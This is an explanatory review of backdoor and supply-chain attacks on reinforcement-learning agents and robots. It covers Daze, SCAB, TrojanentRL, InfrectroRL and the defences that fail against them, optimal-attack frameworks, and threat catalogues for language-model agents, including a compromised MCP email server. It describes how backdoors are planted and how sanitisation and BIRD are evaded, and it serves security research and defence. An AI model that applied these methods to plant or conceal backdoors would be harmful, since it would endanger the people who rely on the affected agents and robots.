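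### Results in simulation

Rathbun and colleagues first tested Daze on three standard MuJoCo tasks: Half Cheetah, a two-legged runner; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and Reacher, an arm that moves its tip to a target. An action is a list of numbers between −1 and 1, one for each joint. The attacker's target action was −1 for every joint, which makes the robots fall over or stop moving. An attack counted as successful if every number was within 0.2 of −1.

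In tasks like these, the length of the dazed period depends on how far the agent's action is from the target. The simulator multiplies the distance by eight and rounds up, so an action that is 0.5 away leads to four random steps. Getting closer shortens the penalty, so the agent can find the target gradually.

Triggers appeared in 1% of training steps. The table gives each attack's success, with the agent's average benign return in brackets. Intersection and Waiter are robot tasks that the team built, and their figures come from the simulated versions.

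| Task | Daze | TrojDRL-C | SleeperNets-C | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% (1,628) | 20.3% (604) | 3.3% (1,511) | (1,736) |
| Hopper | 94.1% (2,322) | 25.6% (985) | 7.5% (1,932) | (2,085) |
| Reacher | 98.5% (−5.1) | 65.5% (−15.8) | 0.0% (−5.3) | (−5.4) |
| Intersection | 92.3% (227) | 65.5% (224) | 99.8% (159) | (238) |
| Waiter | 93.2% (393) | 5.4% (375) | 74.5% (404) | (441) |

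Daze was well hidden in the MuJoCo tasks. The backdoored agents' benign return was about 6% below normal on Half Cheetah and slightly above normal on the other two tasks, and none of these differences is large compared with the variation between training runs.

SleeperNets-C did better than Daze on Intersection, succeeding 99.8% of the time. But its benign return was a third lower than an unpoisoned agent's and varied widely between runs, so the owner would probably notice a problem. On Waiter, its benign return was slightly higher than Daze's, but its success rate was lower and much less consistent.

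The competing attacks' poor results on the MuJoCo tasks are weaker evidence than they look. TrojDRL and SleeperNets were designed for agents that choose from a short list of actions. The Daze paper adapted them for this comparison as the "C" versions, and acknowledges that better adaptations may be possible. Q-Incept is missing because nobody had adapted it. The results show that Daze works on these tasks, but they don't show that an attacker with access to the rewards would do worse.

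The MuJoCo tests also used an artificial trigger, an extra number in the agent's observations that marked triggered and dazed states. A real robot has no such input for an attacker to switch on. These tests show that an agent can learn the backdoor from random penalties alone, but the camera-based tasks are better evidence that someone could activate it.

The 1% figure also includes only the triggers. The dazed steps add another 2% of training steps on Half Cheetah, 0.3% on Hopper and 0.19% on Reacher. Rathbun and colleagues report that poisoning more steps did not improve the rival attacks' results, so they compared each attack at its best setting.

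The length of the penalty mattered more than the number of triggers. In separate runs on Hopper with a 1% poisoning rate, a multiplier of one gave 40% success, while multipliers of eight and sixteen gave 92% and 96%. Doubling the poisoning rate to 2% made the attack less successful at all three settings. With the longest penalty, it also cut the benign return to about 1,400, compared with 2,085 without an attack.

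All the results so far are for agents trained with the PPO algorithm. With TD3, another common algorithm, success on the three MuJoCo tasks was between 99.5% and 100%. This may be because TD3 learns directly that dazed states are bad, whereas PPO has to infer it from the final result of each run.

### Results on Atari games

The Atari games have a short list of possible actions, so the rival attacks could run unmodified. The attacks could also set rewards freely, which explains why SleeperNets did so much better here than in the tests with clipped rewards. The trigger, a small checkerboard in the corner of the screen, appeared in 0.3% of training steps. Benign returns are again in brackets.

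| Game | Daze | Q-Incept | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 99.3% (18,052) | 100% (17,749) | 88.2% (17,113) | 100% (17,194) | (17,322) |
| Frogger | 99.9% (480) | 99.2% (438) | 95.7% (373) | 100% (477) | (380) |
| Pacman | 99.4% (592) | 100% (457) | 98.6% (428) | 100% (525) | (629) |
| Breakout | 97.6% (466) | 100% (456) | 98.5% (495) | 100% (490) | (477) |

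Daze almost matched the success of attacks that have full control of the rewards. Its benign returns were lower than those of TrojDRL and SleeperNets in Breakout, and many of the other differences in return are within the normal variation between runs. Rathbun and colleagues' claim that Daze's benign returns are much better than those of all the earlier attacks is therefore too strong.

Another problem with the comparison is that the benign returns given for Q-Incept are identical to those in the original Q-Incept paper for lower poisoning rates (0.05% in Breakout and 0.1% in the other games). At 0.3%, the original paper reports 18,381 for Q*bert, higher than Daze's return, and 583 for Pacman, almost the same as Daze's. Daze therefore seems to be concealed about as well as Q-Incept in most of these games, despite having much less access.

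Breakout was the hardest game for Daze. Against a DQN agent, the attack succeeded only 74% of the time at the 0.3% rate and 90% at 1%. This is probably because a few random moves do little harm while the ball is far from the paddle, so ignoring the trigger hurts the agent less. The same feature makes Breakout easy for attacks that use rewards.

### Two physical robots

The team then put poisoned policies on real robots. In Intersection, a small wheeled robot called a Turtlebot must let another robot cross first. In Waiter, a larger Fetch robot carries a ball on a plate to a table three metres away. Both policies use images from a depth camera, which records how far away things are.

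The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hung from the ceiling. During training, the simulator had shown a similar shape with small changes in position, size and distance values, so that the policy would still recognise the foam one.

Without the foam plus sign, both robots did their jobs. With it there, the Turtlebot began to stop for the other robot, but drove into that robot after it detected the sign. The Fetch robot turned sharply left, hit a wall and dropped the ball. Rathbun and colleagues believe this was the first time a backdoor in a reinforcement-learning policy had caused harmful behaviour on real robots.

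This is good evidence that such a backdoor can survive the move from simulation to hardware. It is unclear how reliably it does so, because the team published videos and records of the robots' speeds but no success rate for the physical tests. The real test area was also almost identical to the simulated one, including its size and plain walls. A busy street or warehouse would be a harder test.

A real attacker would also have to get the trigger in front of the robot, and to choose a harmful target action before knowing what customers will use the simulator for. In the experiments, the team knew each task and picked an action that would cause a failure. Driving forward at full speed is dangerous for many wheeled robots, but it might do little harm in other tasks.

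### Hiding the attack in ordinary noise

A simulator that adds strange shapes to images and ignores some of the agent's commands can be hard to catch, because legitimate simulators do similar things on purpose. In domain randomisation, developers vary the lighting, blur the images, add sensor faults and disturb the agent's actions so that the policy can cope with a messier real world. A plus sign in a depth image can pass for a sensor fault, since the team's own camera sometimes recorded zeros across part of the image when it faced a bright object. Visual noise and random actions look even more normal than the plus sign.

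Robot training often runs hundreds or thousands of simulations at once, which also helps the attacker because nobody can watch them all. Checking the rewards won't reveal the attack either, because they correctly match what happened in the simulation.

However, this argument for concealment is untested. Rathbun and colleagues did not hide Daze in a full set of randomisation tools and ask anyone to find it. Daze also leaves a pattern that ordinary randomisation shouldn't, because its random actions always follow the agent's refusal to obey a particular signal. A developer who logged the agent's commands alongside the simulator's actual movements could look for this pattern, but wouldn't know the trigger or the target action and would have to search for both without raising too many false alarms.

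### Why clean data is hard to find

Some defences try to remove the trigger after training, whatever attack planted it. State sanitisation learns what clean observations have in common, then strips out anything that doesn't fit. With Daze, the observations come from the attacker's simulator, so the defender has no clean ones to learn from. Recordings from a real robot would avoid this problem, but developers use simulators largely because such recordings are expensive.

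An attacker who expects sanitisation can get round it, even when it uses clean data. Rathbun and colleagues tested sanitisation against Q-Incept in Q*bert. It cut the attack's success rate to 18% with little loss of normal performance, but it did not fully erase the trigger, leaving a large mark in the top left of the image. The team then ran the same procedure in advance and trained the backdoor to respond to that mark. At test time, sanitisation turned the original trigger into the mark the agent had learned to respond to. No setting of the defence then stopped the attack without ruining the agent's play.

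The 2026 paper cites this work as evidence that attackers can also evade BIRD, another defence meant to work against any backdoor. The published experiment tested only sanitisation, so the evidence against BIRD is weaker.

### Reading the simulator's code

Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators that are open source or written in-house, because developers can inspect the code. Inspection is the most direct defence, since Daze must be somewhere in the program. In its plain form, Daze is a short piece of code wrapped around a benign simulator, and a reviewer could find it by looking for code that replaces the agent's action with another.

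A careful attacker would spread the same logic across the randomisation tools, where replacing actions is normal. The reviewer would then have to check whether the noise depends on what the agent just did, which takes longer and makes the backdoor easier to miss. The team accepts that inspection can fail. Inspection also doesn't help a customer who trains on a cloud service, unless they can confirm that the provider is running the code they inspected.

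## Backdoors in third-party policies

A developer who writes the simulator in-house can still end up with a compromised agent if they use policies from someone else. Agents for competitive tasks often practise against ready-made opponents, and some developers download a finished policy from a public site such as Hugging Face. An attacker who supplies the opponent or the finished policy can use it to plant a backdoor.

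### A training partner that rewards mistakes

*Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) describes the Supply-Chain Backdoor (SCAB), in which the attacker supplies a pre-trained agent as a training partner. The attacker can't read or change the victim's observations, rewards or weights. The partner influences the victim only by making legal moves in the game they share.

One part of the partner plays normally for most of the training, and the other trains the victim to take the attacker's target action. Occasionally the partner makes a particular sequence of moves, which will later serve as the trigger. If the victim responds with the target action, the partner helps it, in Pong perhaps by missing the ball. The victim then earns genuine points, and its learning algorithm attributes some of them to the target action.

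Suppose the target action makes the victim lose one point and the partner then gives it three. A victim that responds with probability p gains 2p points on average, so training pushes p towards 1. After training, an opponent who knows the sequence can make the same moves and give nothing back, so the victim takes the target action and loses the point.

Attacks on KataGo targeted weaknesses that the program already had, whereas a SCAB partner creates a new one while the victim is learning. The attacker does not tamper with the simulator or the reward function, so inspecting them would not reveal the attack.

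With 3% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 31–91% of the time, depending on the game. The paper's headline figures are the peak success rate, above 90%, and an 80% fall in the victim's return. The poisoning rate is 120 times the rate TrojDRL needed on Atari games, but TrojDRL's attacker could write the rewards directly.

In the paper's results, poisoning made agents play worse even without the trigger, although the paper describes poisoned agents as indistinguishable from clean ones in normal play. In Pong, where a perfect score is 21, the average score without the trigger fell from 18.9 to 15.3. A developer who had also trained an agent with a trusted partner might notice the difference, but other developers would see an agent that still won comfortably.

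The attacker also has to package extra code with the partner, and a careful customer could inspect that code. The paper considers fine-tuning as a defence, which means training the victim further after the attack. Fine-tuning against a trusted partner may not remove the backdoor if that partner never makes the trigger moves, because the victim then gets no practice responding to them differently.

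The movements of nearby objects can also trigger a backdoor in a robot-like agent. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated wheeled vehicle that drives to a green target and avoids a red obstacle while other objects wander nearby. Researchers in TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, trained the vehicle to pursue the obstacle whenever those objects flanked or followed it. Random wandering did not trigger the backdoor. The experiment shows that bystanders could activate a backdoor without touching the agent's sensors. It is not evidence that an attacker with SCAB's limited access could plant such a backdoor, because the researchers reversed the rewards themselves.

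### A compromised part of the training software

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) presents two attacks at other points in the supply chain. The paper appeared in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026.

TrojanentRL, the first of these attacks, replaces the rollout buffer, which stores an agent's recent observations, actions and rewards until the learning algorithm uses them. Developers usually take the buffer from a library and rarely read its code. The malicious version checks each image for a white mark in the corner and, if it finds one, alters the record so that the target action appears to earn a high reward. In the tests, it poisoned between 0.02% and 0.025% of training samples.

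Retraining the agent from scratch does not help if the developer reuses the same buffer, because the buffer plants the backdoor in every new policy. Vyas and colleagues therefore call TrojanentRL completely robust against all defences that rely on retraining. But retraining with a clean copy of the buffer should produce a clean policy. The paper reports no test of TrojanentRL against a defence.

The claim that TrojanentRL needs much less access than earlier attacks also needs qualifying, because the buffer holds the records that an outer-loop attacker wants to edit, and malicious code inside it can change them. The attacker's advantage is that the customer installs the code, so the attacker doesn't need to break in. Vyas and colleagues cite an example from other software, torchtriton, a malicious package on Python's public package index that installers downloaded instead of the genuine package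 of the same name. They cite no such case involving a reinforcement-learning component.

### Editing a finished policy

InfrectroRL, the second attack, needs no access to training. The attacker copies a finished policy, changes some of its weights, and uploads the result under a name close to the original. This requires no training, validation or test data, and it takes minutes of computing time rather than hours or days.

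The attack alters a path through the network, one neuron per layer, so that it responds to a small pattern of pixels. On ordinary images the path stays inactive and the rest of the network determines the action. When the pattern appears, the path activates, and its signal grows from layer to layer until the target action outweighs every other.

The neurons on this path no longer do their original job. On ordinary images, the edited policy therefore behaves like the original with those neurons removed. Vyas and colleagues use this to limit how much normal performance can change:

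|J(π) − J(πₚ)| ≤ 2r_max [γd/(1 − γ)² + B/(σ(1 − γ))]

J is the expected return, π the original policy and πₚ the policy without the path. The largest possible reward is r_max, d is an upper limit on how much the two policies' state transitions differ, B measures how strongly the removed connections influenced the output, and σ is the normal randomness in the agent's actions. If B is small, it will be hard to tell the two policies apart with a performance test.

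The bound can be loose. If r_max is 1 and γ is 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. With B/σ = 0.01 and d = 0, the edit can change the return by at most 2, but raising d to 0.001 increases that limit to about 22. The theorem also covers a network with one hidden layer and does not extend directly to the convolutional networks commonly used for images. For Atari agents, the measured scores are better evidence.

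### Results on six Atari games

Vyas and colleagues compared both attacks with TrojDRL and BadRL, another backdoor that requires access to training. The table shows how often each backdoored agent took the target action when the trigger was present and, in brackets, how much of a clean agent's performance it kept without the trigger.

| Game | TrojDRL | BadRL | TrojanentRL | InfrectroRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
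| Pong | 99% (99%) | 100% (100%) | 97% (100%) | 99% (100%) |
| Breakout | 27% (95%) | 90% (95%) | 30% (98%) | 100% (100%) |
| Q*bert | 33% (78%) | 50% (76%) | 31% (90%) | 100% (85%) |
| Space Invaders | 27% (95%) | 100% (79%) | 23% (98%) | 100% (100%) |
| Seaquest | 99% (76%) | 100% (92%) | 97% (76%) | 100% (87%) |
| Beam Rider | 100% (90%) | 100% (95%) | 100% (91%) | 100% (94%) |

TrojanentRL's success rate was within four percentage points of TrojDRL's in every game, which makes sense because the two poison training in much the same way and differ mainly in how the attacker gains access. InfrectroRL succeeded at least 99% of the time in all six games. Its trigger reduced the agent's score by 73–100%, though BadRL's trigger reduced it more in Space Invaders and Beam Rider.

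TrojDRL performed much worse here than in earlier tests. In Breakout, for example, it succeeded 27% of the time, compared with more than 98% before. The settings differed, but a comparison with such a weak baseline is poor evidence that editing a policy works better than poisoning its training. InfrectroRL's own results do not depend on the comparison.

### Two defences that failed

SHINE and BIRD are leading defences against backdoors in reinforcement learning. Both try to identify the trigger from the agent's observations and then retrain the policy to remove its effect. Vyas and colleagues tested them on three games. The table gives the backdoored agents' average scores after each defence.

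| Game | TrojDRL after SHINE | InfrectroRL after SHINE | TrojDRL after BIRD | InfrectroRL after BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | −20.4 | 20.0 | −19.9 |
| Breakout | 330 | 5.0 | 275 | 16.9 |
| Space Invaders | 545 | 190 | 548 | 263.5 |

Both defences restored good play after TrojDRL but mostly failed against InfrectroRL. This is more direct evidence against BIRD than the earlier work on evading state sanitisation. But the claim that InfrectroRL "entirely bypasses" both defences is too strong. In Space Invaders, agents backdoored with InfrectroRL scored between 115 and 620 after BIRD was applied. A clean agent averages about 600, so the defence seems to have worked at least once.

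InfrectroRL may survive retraining because its path is inactive on ordinary images, and the learning algorithm is unlikely to change a neuron that contributes nothing to the agent's choices. Vyas and colleagues suggest looking for backdoors in the network's neuron activity instead of in the agent's observations, but they did not test such a defence against InfrectroRL.

### The access each attack needs

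| Attack | What the attacker supplies | Access during training | What activates the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAB | A training partner | Only the partner's legal moves | A sequence of moves by another player |
| TrojanentRL | A software component | Stored observations, actions and rewards | A mark in the agent's image |
| InfrectroRL | An edited copy of a finished policy | None | A pixel pattern in the agent's image |

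InfrectroRL needs the least access to training, but its attacker must later place an exact pattern in the agent's input, which can be as hard as carrying out any other observation attack. To trigger the backdoor, a SCAB attacker only has to play against the victim or control something that moves near it.

### Why not simply break the policy?

A policy backdoored with InfrectroRL can pass the customer's tests, go into use, and fail when the attacker chooses. Such policies kept at least 85% of normal performance in every game and all of it in three. Someone who can edit a policy file could instead fill it with random numbers, or replace it with a policy that drives into walls, but the customer would reject a broken policy after the first test run.

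The attacker might also hide malware in the file, since some formats, including Python's pickle, can run code when a program loads them. That could do more damage than a backdoored policy, but a customer can refuse such formats. Refusing them does not stop InfrectroRL, which changes only numbers that the file is supposed to contain.

A stronger objection is that a dishonest supplier doesn't need InfrectroRL. Anyone who trains a policy to give away controls its rewards and data, so they could use TrojDRL or SleeperNets instead. InfrectroRL is most useful to an attacker who tampers with someone else's policy, either to exploit the original publisher's reputation or to avoid the cost of training.

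### What signatures and provenance records prove

To sign a policy, the publisher computes a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file's contents. The customer recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed list. According to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a valid signature shows that nobody has changed the files since the publisher signed them, but it does not guarantee that the model performs well or is robust. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue.

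A signature would reveal that an InfrectroRL attacker had swapped an edited file for the original. The attacker could instead publish the edited policy under a similar name and sign it with their own key, and the signature would not stop this unless the customer checked whose it was. An insider could also edit the policy between training and signing, so CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible.

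Google (2025) argues that signing a model during training and checking the signature before every use lets users trust the model, provided the training infrastructure is not compromised. TrojanentRL compromises that infrastructure. SCAB needs only a malicious training partner, so a developer whose infrastructure is otherwise sound can unknowingly sign a backdoored agent.

A signature also protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the code and metadata around a model. Publishers often leave these files unsigned when they sign the weights. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs prevents that attack. For a training partner, the bundle should include the extra code that SCAB needs, although a malicious supplier can sign that code too.

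Provenance records describe where a policy came from and how its producer made it. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains that records under SLSA, a software-security framework, cover the source code and build environment, while a software bill of materials lists the components. Neither identifies the registry that delivered the files. A bill of materials would list TrojanentRL's rollout buffer but would not show that it was malicious. Once someone discovered the problem, owners could use the list to find every policy trained with that buffer.

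A customer could go further and rebuild the file from its recorded inputs. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked 198 popular repositories of compressed language models, and none recorded enough for an outsider to reproduce the file exactly. When they supplied missing build details for four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files. Repeating a policy's whole training run would probably be harder than repeating a compression step. Even an exact match would prove only that the producer followed the recorded process. If that process included a malicious partner or buffer, the rebuilt policy would have the same backdoor.

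### What behavioural tests can find

A performance test measures how well a policy does only in the situations the test covers, so it can't rule out a backdoor whose trigger never appears in them. It can catch a poorly hidden backdoor if the tester knows what score to expect. InfrectroRL's backdoor in Q*bert, for example, caused a 15% loss.

Suppose a SCAB trigger is a sequence of eight moves, each chosen from six options. There are 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, such sequences, so a test opponent that moved at random for 200,000 steps would have only about an 11% chance of producing the trigger. Even if it did, the tester would have to recognise one bad response as more than an ordinary mistake.

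Other methods search for the backdoor itself. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches from TrojAI. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a network's parameters and works best on small models when the defender has similar models to compare. Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates the backdoor, which takes more computing power. Both can produce false alarms, because clean models sometimes have accidental weaknesses that resemble backdoors. Removing a known backdoor without harming normal performance is still an unsolved problem, and defenders can't be sure that a repaired model is clean.

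Comparing a downloaded policy file with a trusted copy of the original is simpler and would immediately reveal InfrectroRL's edit. This would not help if the original already contained a backdoor or if the customer had no trusted copy.

A text filter would have found no written instruction to the agent in a partner's legal moves, a software library or a file of network weights.

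## Frameworks for describing and designing attacks

Researchers use "framework" for both formal methods of calculating the best attack on an agent and catalogues that help security teams plan what to protect. In the formal methods, an attacker can change rewards, actions and the environment's responses. Most of the catalogues for language-model agents that appeared in 2026 have no category for rewards or environment responses.

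### Four kinds of attack in one model

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, divide each step of an agent's loop into four moments. The attacker can change something at each of them:

1. **State.** The environment is about to enter state s, and the attacker puts it in s† instead, for example by moving the parcel robot to another corridor.
2. **Observation.** The sensors produce o, and the agent receives o†.
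3. **Action.** The agent chooses a, and the environment receives a†.
4. **Reward.** The environment issues r, and the agent receives r†.

Some changes are physically impossible and others would reveal the attack, so the model limits the attacker to a set of permitted changes at each moment. For a camera image, the set might contain only images within ε of the true one. The same model also describes attacks on a single channel. For example, if the set for actions contains only the agent's own choice, the attacker can't change actions.

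The attacker has its own reward function, g(s, a, r). An attacker that only wants to do harm uses g = −r. One that wants the agent to follow a target policy π† sets g to 1 when the agent's action matches π† and to 0 otherwise.

If the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker also faces an MDP, as KataGo's adversaries did. The paper calls this a meta-MDP. Its state is what the attacker has seen so far in the current step: first s, then (s, o), then (s, o, a), and finally (s, o, a, r). Its actions are the permitted changes. The attacker moves four times for each step the victim takes, so the discount factor per move is γ^(1/4), which gives γ over the full step.

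An attacker therefore needs no special algorithm. It can use any standard planning method if it knows the environment and the victim's policy, or learn by trial and error against the victim if it knows neither. McMahan and colleagues prove that the time needed to find the best attack grows only polynomially with the size of the task, as long as the number of possible rewards is finite or the attacker does not alter rewards. This result is useful to an attacker on a small grid, but not much help in a game as large as Go.

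The model's four labels cover more attacks than they first appear to. An opponent's legal move in a board game counts as a change of state if the permitted changes are limited to positions one move away. Daze, the simulator backdoor, combines an observation attack with an action attack.

Poisoning fits this framework less well, because the proofs assume a victim that has finished learning. The paper extends them to victims that remember a limited history, but an agent in training changes its policy with every update. The attacker's state would have to include everything the agent has learned, such as its table of Q values, and exact planning over that state is infeasible for a large neural network.

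### Choosing when to strike

Suppose the parcel robot makes two stops. At the first desk, it hands over a small parcel worth 4. At the second, it has a large parcel worth 10, but the chance that someone is there to take it is only 50%. An attacker can replace one action per run with "drive on", which loses the reward for that stop. The discount factor is 0.9.

The attacker's state has to record which desk the robot has reached, whether someone is there, and whether the attacker still has its override. (The last item is an addition to the basic model, in which the permitted changes depend only on the current step.) The attacker then works backwards. If the robot reaches the second desk, someone is there and the override is unused, striking does 10 points of damage. At the first desk, the choice is between

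- striking now, for damage of 4
- waiting, for expected damage of 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5

Without an attack, the robot's expected return is 4 + 4.5 = 8.5. Attacking at the first desk would cut this to 4.5, but waiting cuts it to 4, so the attacker waits.

If the chance of finding someone at the second desk falls to 40%, waiting is worth 3.6 and the attacker should strike at once. The break-even probability is 4/9, about 44%. A fixed rule such as "strike at the first opportunity" or "save the override for the biggest parcel" fails in one of these two cases. The look-ahead attack on the simulated racing car approximated the same calculation.

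### Attacks on actions

Overriding an agent's actions can do more harm than deceiving it about where it is. McMahan and colleagues computed the best attacks on an agent that crosses a 10-by-10 grid in 20 steps. The agent gains 1 point for every step it spends at the goal and loses 20 each time it enters a square of lava. The attacker could act only in two unmonitored areas near the edges. The agent scored 3 without an attack, −100 when false observations led it into lava, and −160 when the attacker overrode its actions to force it in. When the attacker moved the agent directly, it scored 0, because an agent dropped into lava walked out again.

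That ranking comes from one small grid, but it shows why an attacker might target the actuator rather than the camera. When the actuator is attacked, the agent can see exactly what is happening and still be unable to do anything about it.

Many robots choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a wheel, and an attacker can alter each choice slightly. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes two such attacks by Lee and colleagues, who tested them in simulations of a spacecraft and a walking robot. The simpler attack makes the small change that most reduces the immediate reward. The other accounts for later effects and applies a limited amount of change at the moments and joints where it will do the most damage.

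Something close to an action attack has already happened to language-model agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a compromised email server that agents accessed through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The server added a hidden copy address to the agents' outgoing messages, so the attacker received everything they sent. This went unnoticed for an extended period. In the terms of the unified model, the agent chose a and the email system received a†. Chu classifies the incident as a supply-chain attack, which correctly describes how the attacker got in.

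#### Action poisoning

If the agent is still learning, an override also corrupts its experience. The agent records the action it chose, but the reward and the next state come from the action the attacker substituted.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between three actions with average rewards of 1.0, 0.4 and 0, and the attacker wants it to settle on the second. Whenever the agent picks the first action, the attacker makes the environment carry out the third instead. The agent concludes that the first action is worth 0 and learns to choose the second, which does earn 0.4. As training goes on, the agent picks the first action less often, so the attacker intervenes less often. Every reward is genuine, so a check for rewards outside the normal range would find nothing.

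Teaching the agent to choose the third action is harder. No available action earns less than 0, so the attacker can't make the alternatives look worse than the target. It has to make the target look better by carrying out the first action whenever the agent picks the third. It also has to carry out the third action whenever the agent picks the first, or the two would look equally good. The agent then sees average rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1.0 for the three actions and comes to prefer the third, but the attacker must intervene at almost every step until training ends. This problem arises because action poisoning can only pass off one real outcome as another. An attacker who can write any number into the reward log doesn't have it.

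In a 2021 paper, *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Lai studied action poisoning by an attacker with no inside knowledge. McMahan and colleagues say such attacks come close to their goal over time if the victim uses a no-regret algorithm, although nobody has shown that these attacks are the best possible. A later method, LcBT, extends the idea to continuous actions by dividing the range of actions into a tree and searching for the branch that harms the agent most. According to *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the total manipulation it requires can grow more slowly than the length of training, again assuming the victim learns efficiently.

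### The defender's problem as a game

A defence built against one known attack invites the attacker to switch to another. McMahan and colleagues therefore ask for the policy that does best against the strongest reply to it. The victim commits to a policy π, and the attacker then chooses an attack ν from BR(π), the set of attacks that serve it best against π. The victim solves

maximise over π: min V(π, ν), over all ν in BR(π)

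where V is the victim's expected return. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game: one player commits first and the other responds.

Suppose the parcel robot has a second route, worth 6, past security cameras that keep the attacker away. A robot with ordinary training takes the first route, because it is worth 8.5. Under the best attack the first route is worth only 4, so the second is the robust choice. If no attacker turns up, the robot earns 2.5 points less on the second route than it would have on the first.

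In the grid experiment, the precaution did not reduce the agent's reward. The robust policy passed between the two unmonitored areas and still earned 3 under the strongest attack. The layout was favourable because a safe path happened to be as short as the dangerous one. The agent also knew in advance where the attacker could operate.

Computing such a policy is NP-hard if the attacker can falsify observations. No known method quickly finds an optimal policy, or even a nearly optimal one, in every case. In the proof, the attacker has exactly one permitted false observation for each state. This attacker has no decisions to make, so the victim is equivalent to an agent with poor sensors. Finding the best policy for such an agent was already known to be NP-hard.

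The problem becomes much easier if the victim can see the true state, the attacker can't falsify it, and there are finitely many possible rewards. For a task with a fixed number of steps, the defender can work backwards from the end. For each action available at the last step, the defender finds the attacker's best reply, then keeps the action that leaves the victim best off. The defender then repeats this for each earlier step. Randomising doesn't help the victim here, because the attacker sees the chosen action before replying. This method works for any attacker whose goal the defender knows. If the attacker's only goal is to do harm, there are also efficient methods for tasks with no fixed end, and the victim can learn the defence through practice.

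Most published attacks alter observations, which is the kind of attack that makes an optimal defence intractable. McMahan and colleagues warn that even an optimal policy that is easy to compute may be useless against a powerful enough attacker. If an attacker can override every action, for example, all policies are equally bad.

### Catalogues for deep reinforcement learning

Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π∗s*, drew up an early list of the parts of a deep reinforcement-learning agent that an attacker could target. They illustrated most of it with a self-driving car:

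- **Environment:** someone rearranges obstacles on the road.
- **Sensors:** a laser blinds the camera.
- **Reward signal:** the car's reward depends on its distance from the destination, and false GPS signals distort it.
- **Experience memory:** an intruder edits the stored records that the car learns from.
- **Actuator:** the car carries out a different action from the one it chose.

They also classified attackers. A passive attacker only watches, perhaps to copy the policy, while an active one interferes. Attackers also differ in what they know about the agent and its environment, how much they can change, and whether they act during or after training.

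Much of Behzadan and Munir's list has held up. TrojanentRL's malicious buffer corrupts what they called "experience memory", and they had already noted that tampering with an actuator poisons the agent's record of its own actions. Their table of published attacks, however, had columns only for observations, states and rewards. They also treated competition between learning agents as a separate field, because an attacker need not be a learning agent. The adversarial opponents that Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced two years later belong to both fields. The list has no entry for a finished policy supplied with a backdoor.

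*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2025 survey, sorts attacks by whether they perturb the state, the reward, the action or the model. It also records whether each attack works during or after training, and whether it requires inside knowledge. The survey is broader than the 2018 list but sorts attacks less consistently. It puts environment dynamics under "state", and its description of environment attacks includes altering the reward function, even though reward attacks have their own class. One attack in the action class feeds agents false observations. The reward class includes ReLara, which is not an attack but a method that helps agents learn when rewards are rare.

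The survey defines its model class as tampering with a policy's structure or weights, but the three studies it describes there are about copying a policy by watching or querying it. Attacks like InfrectroRL, which edits a finished policy, fit the definition, but the survey gives no example of them in this class. The survey also has no class for opponents who win through legal moves.

### Catalogues for language-model agents

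Security teams that work with AI commonly start from two references, neither of which is specifically about agents. One is MITRE ATLAS. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes it as a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques against AI systems, modelled on the older ATT&CK catalogue. The other is a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its current edition is AI 100-2e2025.

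Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 such frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together. They argue that most frameworks assume predictable software, clear trust boundaries, no memory between tasks, and recognisably malicious inputs. The threats fall into nine categories, including injection, memory poisoning, data leakage, and exploitation of trust between agents, none of which is about rewards or environment dynamics. The frameworks scored lowest on non-determinism, the problem that an agent may behave differently each time, averaging 1.23 on a three-point scale where the team expected at least 2.

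The best overall result, 65.3% for a project run by OWASP, is probably a percentage of the maximum score rather than of threats covered, since the review also reports that no framework covers a majority of any single category. The list of threats also needs some caution, because a generative AI system produced about 1,700 candidates and one certified professional carried out the initial expert review.

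Chu's survey of April 2026 classifies attacks by the layer of the agent they target and by the delay between planting the attack and its effect. It divides an agent into seven layers: the underlying model, reasoning, memory, tools, coordination with other agents, the surrounding software ecosystem, and governance. It divides the delay into four classes. In the first three, the effect is immediate, comes later in the same session, or comes in a later session. The fourth covers attacks that are not bounded by sessions, such as a backdoor in the model's weights that stays inactive until triggered.

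Chu argues for classifying attacks by layer because the usual labels lead defenders to the wrong defences. OWASP's list of risks gives the same label to the email incident and to a flaw that let project files make GitHub Copilot run an attacker's commands. The email incident calls for checking where a server came from, while the Copilot flaw calls for isolating what tools return. Chu also offers a theorem that a defence that inspects only one layer can't detect an attack that changes only another. This is true almost by definition, since such an attack leaves what the defence inspects unchanged, but it is a useful warning against relying on a single filter.

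Chu also concludes that researchers neglect the most severe threats, but this finding is weaker. Of 144 classifications of 116 papers, only nine concern slow attacks on the top three layers, whereas an even spread across the grid's 28 cells would have put about 31 in those six cells. However, Chu coded the papers alone and assigned doubtful cases to the lower layer and the faster class, which moves papers out of those six cells.

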